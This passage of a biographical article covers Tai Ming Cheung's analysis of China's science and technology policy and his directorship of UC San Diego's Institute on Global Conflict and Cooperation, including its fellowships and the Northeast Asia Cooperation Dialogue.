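Cheung revised his model of Chinese technology that November, in *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development* (Cheung, 2025). The "S" in SAMI now stands for "strong" instead of "selective". Mao's China was so poor that it could afford only a few major projects. After the Belgrade bombing, the leadership began a broad weapons program that included anti-ship missiles, anti-satellite weapons and stealth fighters. Under Xi, the state supports a much longer list of technologies and wants more of them to be original.

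Xi has also brought science policy under tighter party control. In 2023 the party created a Central Science and Technology Commission, which discloses little about itself, so Cheung pieces together its workings from minor official documents. A Beijing city report shows that it had met three times by early 2024, and a notice from the natural resources ministry identifies the minister as a member. Because that ministry has only a small role in technology, Cheung reasons that the commission's membership is probably broad. His careful work reveals much more about the commission's membership than about its decisions.

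In the report's boldest claim, Cheung writes that the weapons displayed at the September 2025 military parade in Beijing showed China's defense industry "decisively shifting" from advanced imitation to original innovation in every sector. His examples include the GJ-11, an uncrewed combat aircraft that can fly alongside piloted ones, and a laser weapon for ships and vehicles. A parade can show that China has built such weapons, but not how well they work or how much their designers borrowed, and Cheung does not trace the design of any of them.

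His evidence on civilian technology suggests slower progress. In 2018 a Chinese state newspaper listed 35 technologies for which China depended on other countries, and a 2023 review by Chinese media found that 14 remained. But Chinese assessments still expected the country to trail the leaders in computer chips, industrial software and aircraft engines in 2030. Arms makers may be ahead of civilian industry, but they also need chips and engines. China has more large scientific facilities than any other country, yet Cheung considers only a handful world-class. He thinks China will need at least another one to two decades to build a first-rate system for original research.

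Artificial intelligence is a small part of this analysis. The November report lists it with semiconductors and quantum technology as a field that matters to both the economy and the military, but has no section on it. The article on militarization does not discuss it. In the State Department program, other researchers wrote the pieces on AI.

Cheung ends the report with advice for Washington. He warns that the Trump administration's cuts to research funding could help China catch up sooner, and he proposes putting a cabinet-rank official in charge of American science and technology policy. He argues that responsibility for science policy is now scattered among too many competing departments, and that the White House science office is too small and too junior to coordinate them. His model for the new post is Vannevar Bush, the engineer who organized American military research in the Second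 World War. Cheung does not want the United States to copy China's centralized system, and he credits much of past American success to market-led research.

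## Directing the institute and teaching at UC San Diego

Cheung has directed IGCC, where he does this research, since 2012. The institute grew out of a dispute over the University of California's management of Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the laboratories that design nuclear weapons. When the university's contract came up for review in 1981, faculty argued over these ties. Governor Jerry Brown and the university's president, David Saxon, agreed to consider a separate unit that would study peace and security alongside the laboratories' work. According to IGCC's own history, a special committee recommended the institute in March 1982 to study situations that could escalate into large-scale war, "especially, but not exclusively, nuclear war."

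The physicist Herbert York became the institute's first director in July 1983. He had worked on the Manhattan Project and had been the first head of Livermore, one of the laboratories in dispute. He had also led the American negotiators in nuclear test ban talks under President Carter.

John Ruggie succeeded York in 1989 and added climate change to the agenda. Susan Shirk succeeded Ruggie in 1991. When she left for the State Department in 1997, Stephan Haggard stood in until Peter Cowhey took over in 1999. Shirk then returned for a second term. IGCC has dated that term both 2007 to 2012 and 2006 to 2010, but it cannot have ended in 2010 because IGCC records list her as director in October 2011.

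### From research fellow to director

Cheung joined IGCC when he arrived at UC San Diego in 2004 and was still a research fellow there in July 2007. He also served as an associate research scientist. By August 2012 he was a professor at the School of International Relations and Pacific Studies, now the School of Global Policy and Strategy (GPS). His biographies give no start date for his professorship, but it most likely began between 2007 and 2012.

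The university announced his appointment as director on August 2, 2012. Clark (2012), in *Tai Ming Cheung Appointed New Director of UC Institute on Global Conflict*, quotes Shirk praising his "entrepreneurial and managerial gifts" and crediting him with several of IGCC's most productive projects. Sandra Brown, the vice chancellor for research, cited his work bringing together UC scholars and colleagues in China. Both were probably referring to SITC, his project on Chinese technology, which the university described as the largest of its kind in the country.

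Cheung became director in 2012, although the interviewer in IGCC's 2020 interview with him gives the year as 2013. The announcement supports the earlier date, as does IGCC's listing of him as director at a September 2012 meeting in Dalian, China. The interviewer may have counted from his first full year.

### The plans of 2012 and what came of them

According to the announcement, Cheung planned to work with more UC campuses, strengthen IGCC's ties with Livermore and Los Alamos, and build on its success in funding doctoral research.

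The doctoral plan soon ran into funding problems. IGCC had awarded dissertation fellowships since 1984, funded by research programs of the UC president's office. Shingler (2022), in *IGCC Welcomes Courtenay Monroe as Chair, Steering Committee*, reports that this funding ended and that IGCC suspended the fellowships until it found new money in the late 2010s. She does not give the year they stopped, but it was probably after Cheung took over, since he was still talking about building on the program in 2012.

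Neil Narang, a political scientist at UC Santa Barbara, credits Cheung with maintaining the fellowships through "very tough financial times" (Narang 2020, *Neil Narang Joins IGCC as Research Director*). Narang was joining Cheung's leadership team when he said this. "Reviving" would be more accurate than "maintaining", and Cheung shares the credit for the revival with T.J. Pempel, the Berkeley professor who chaired the committee that awards the fellowships.

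For 2026–27 the program has ten fellows from seven campuses, according to IGCC (2026). IGCC counts nearly 600 fellows since 1991 and more than $6.6 million in support, or about $11,000 each. These totals are a poor measure of growth under Cheung because earlier counts are inconsistent. In June 2022 Shingler counted nearly 500 students, while IGCC's review of 2018 to 2022 already listed 600 fellowships and more than $8 million in grants. The counts may differ because some students, including Narang, received more than one award. The review also reports that applications nearly tripled in five years, but the program was just recovering from its suspension when that period began.

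Cheung's plan for the laboratories went better. In 2021 IGCC, Livermore and Los Alamos started a Washington-based postdoctoral fellowship in technology and international security. It had six fellows in September 2026. Of the two new ones, one studies nuclear deterrence and the other how the United States governs its activities in space.

IGCC opened an office at the university's Washington center in the same year. Cheung's 2012 plans, as the university reported them, did not include one. Narang had called for a stronger presence in Washington and closer ties to the laboratories when he became research director in September 2020. He has also directed the postdoctoral program since it began. The office and the program both started under Cheung, but Narang probably deserves much of the credit.

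IGCC took over the University of California Conference on International Cooperation in 2020 to reach more campuses. The conference, which began in 2016, brings together junior and senior scholars from across the university and has met at six campuses. IGCC's staff remained concentrated in San Diego, where three of its four research directors worked in 2022. Its list of other researchers included 13 people at San Diego and 10 at four other campuses.

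Cheung also inherited IGCC's environmental research and its summer course on nuclear weapons policy, which has run since 2003. Newer work includes programs on democracy, disinformation and the education of military officers. IGCC says it more than doubled the number of its research initiatives between the start of 2020 and 2022. Some were far from Cheung's own subject. In 2020, an IGCC program that connects inventors with investors and government helped raise more than $250,000 for a low-cost ventilator for COVID-19 patients.

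### The Northeast Asia Cooperation Dialogue

Shirk founded the Northeast Asia Cooperation Dialogue (NEACD) in 1993, nearly two decades before Cheung became director. It brings together diplomats, defense officials, military officers and scholars from China, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. North Korea has sometimes sent a delegation.

NEACD is a Track 1.5 dialogue, an unofficial meeting of officials and non-officials. According to IGCC's program review, *Northeast Asia Cooperation Dialogue* (2026), the rules are that officials speak for themselves and everything stays off the record, so a diplomat can try out an idea without committing a government to it. Shirk says officials usually outnumber the private participants.

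Military officers and defense officials also hold their own meeting, which began in 1997. Since 2011 an index has supported the meeting by ranking the six countries by how open they are about their armed forces. The 2019 edition showed a significant decline in openness, and the next showed a modest improvement. In 2021 Cheung and Patrick Hulme argued that better information of this kind can help prevent wars.

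Some of the most useful conversations take place outside the main room. At the 2024 session in Tokyo, Jung Pak, the senior State Department official for North Korea, met China's envoy for the Korean peninsula, Liu Xiaoming. She raised North Korea's arms transfers to Russia and asked China to stop sending North Korean asylum seekers home.

The dialogue came closest to official diplomacy in April 2006, also in Tokyo. The six governments were then negotiating over North Korea's nuclear program in the Six-Party Talks, which ran from 2003 to 2009. The chief American, South Korean and North Korean negotiators attended the NEACD session, and World Bank and International Monetary Fund representatives discussed the economy with North Korean officials. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test six months later.

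North Korea helped plan the dialogue in July 1993 but did not send a delegation until the October 2002 session in Moscow. It then attended seven of the ten sessions through 2011. It skipped the 2005 session in Seoul after asking the organizers to move it to another country. Since Cheung became director, North Korea has attended only two of twelve sessions, in 2012 and 2016, both in China.

Cheung had little control over whether North Korea attended. It planned to attend a 2014 session in Vladivostok, but the organizers moved the session to California after Russia annexed Crimea, and the North Koreans did not attend. Ryan (2025), in *What Era Are We In?*, reports that they have a standing invitation. But Cheung overstated the dialogue's reach in 2020, when he said one of its main aims had been "engaging regularly with North Korea", which by then had been absent for almost four years.

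The most recent session took place in Seoul on July 23 and 24, 2026. It was the 34th according to IGCC's review, but the 36th according to an IGCC podcast. North Korea was absent again. Shingler (2026) writes in *Rival Blocs?* that North Korea had not taken part since 2009, but the review lists North Korean delegations in 2012 and 2016, and Ryan also gives 2016 as the country's last appearance.

Much of the discussion in Seoul concerned North Korea's estimated 60 nuclear warheads. A few participants thought getting North Korea to give them up was no longer realistic. Others warned that dropping the goal would devastate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The American and South Korean sides disagreed sharply about whether the United States should return the tactical nuclear weapons it removed from South Korea in 1991.

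Cheung argued that assessments of a country's readiness for war should cover its industry, social resilience and ability to mobilize its economy, as well as its military. This approach, which he calls "Bello Economics", extends the argument of his 2025 work on China's preparations for war to other countries.

Shirk told the participants that the dialogue was meant to prevent two hostile blocs in the region, and that "it looks like we do have two hostile blocs." Da Wei, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, was a little more hopeful. He says in *A Sea of Uncertainty* (Da, Greitens and Suzuki, 2026) that the situation has improved slightly in the past two years because American relations with China and Russia have become more stable.

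Shingler, IGCC's associate director, contrasts Shirk's faith in what individuals can do with Cheung's emphasis on long-term forces that are hard to change. Cheung's research supports that description, but he does not always explain events this way. In *The Trump Revolution* (Cheung, Freund and Mildenberger, 2026), he attributes much of the recent change in American policy toward China to President Trump personally.

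IGCC concedes that nobody can know whether NEACD has prevented a war, and its review assesses a program that it hosts itself. The strongest evidence for the dialogue's value is continued attendance. Russian and Chinese participants kept coming after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and the 2024 session drew a record 65 people. This shows that participants find the meetings worthwhile, but any effect on their governments is much harder to establish.

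Under Cheung, others have done most of the work of leading the dialogue. Robert Thomas, a retired American vice admiral, chaired it for several years, and Haggard now directs it. The Carnegie foundation has provided more than $3 million over the past 16 years. Cheung's main contribution has been to keep an inherited program going at an institute that was short of money.

### Teaching

At the UC San Diego School of Global Policy and Strategy, Cheung teaches China's international relations and national security, and Chinese security and technology policy. The school and IGCC describe his courses in the same words, without titles or reading lists. The subjects closely match his research. He has written about topics in the first since the 1980s, and the second overlaps with *Fortifying China* and *Innovate to Dominate*.

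In 2020, Cheung said that students of international relations need broader training than they traditionally get, including in economics, domestic politics and new research methods. His work on China's defense industry draws on both economics and domestic politics. He also teaches outside the classroom, through SITC's summer courses and at events for other scholars. In May 2026 he spoke in Washington to UC faculty who wanted their research to reach policymakers. According to IGCC (2026), he told them that they needed both rigorous analysis and an understanding of the constraints policymakers work under.

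### Sharing the directorship

Cheung now directs IGCC jointly with Narang. IGCC lists Cheung alone as director for the NEACD session of September 2025, but introduces both men as co-directors in a podcast recorded in early January 2026. The change probably happened between those dates, although IGCC's pages do not give a date for it.

IGCC's June 2026 news report on the May event in Washington still calls Cheung "director". This title is almost certainly outdated, because *Promises, Pitfalls, and Pathways to Policy Influence*, IGCC's invitation to the same event, calls him co-director. His GPS page also has the old title.

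The two men's biographies suggest how they divide the work, though neither sets out a formal arrangement. According to *Neil Narang*, a biography from CISAC, a Stanford center for security research, Narang leads the programs on nuclear security, emerging technologies, great power competition and alliances. He also directs the postdoctoral fellowship and the nuclear policy course, which has trained more than 550 people. Cheung works on China, defense innovation, and the links between economics and security. Both list great power competition among their subjects.

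As a doctoral student at UC San Diego, Narang took part in three IGCC summer courses and held two IGCC fellowships during the Great Recession, when other research money was scarce. His promotion gives IGCC a leader from a campus other than San Diego, which fits Cheung's 2012 plan better than the 2022 staff list did.

Narang is also the university's interim associate vice president for its national laboratories. He helps oversee its relationship with Los Alamos and Livermore, the ties that divided the faculty in 1981. This should make it easier for IGCC to work with the laboratories, as Cheung had hoped, but may make it harder for the institute to study them independently.
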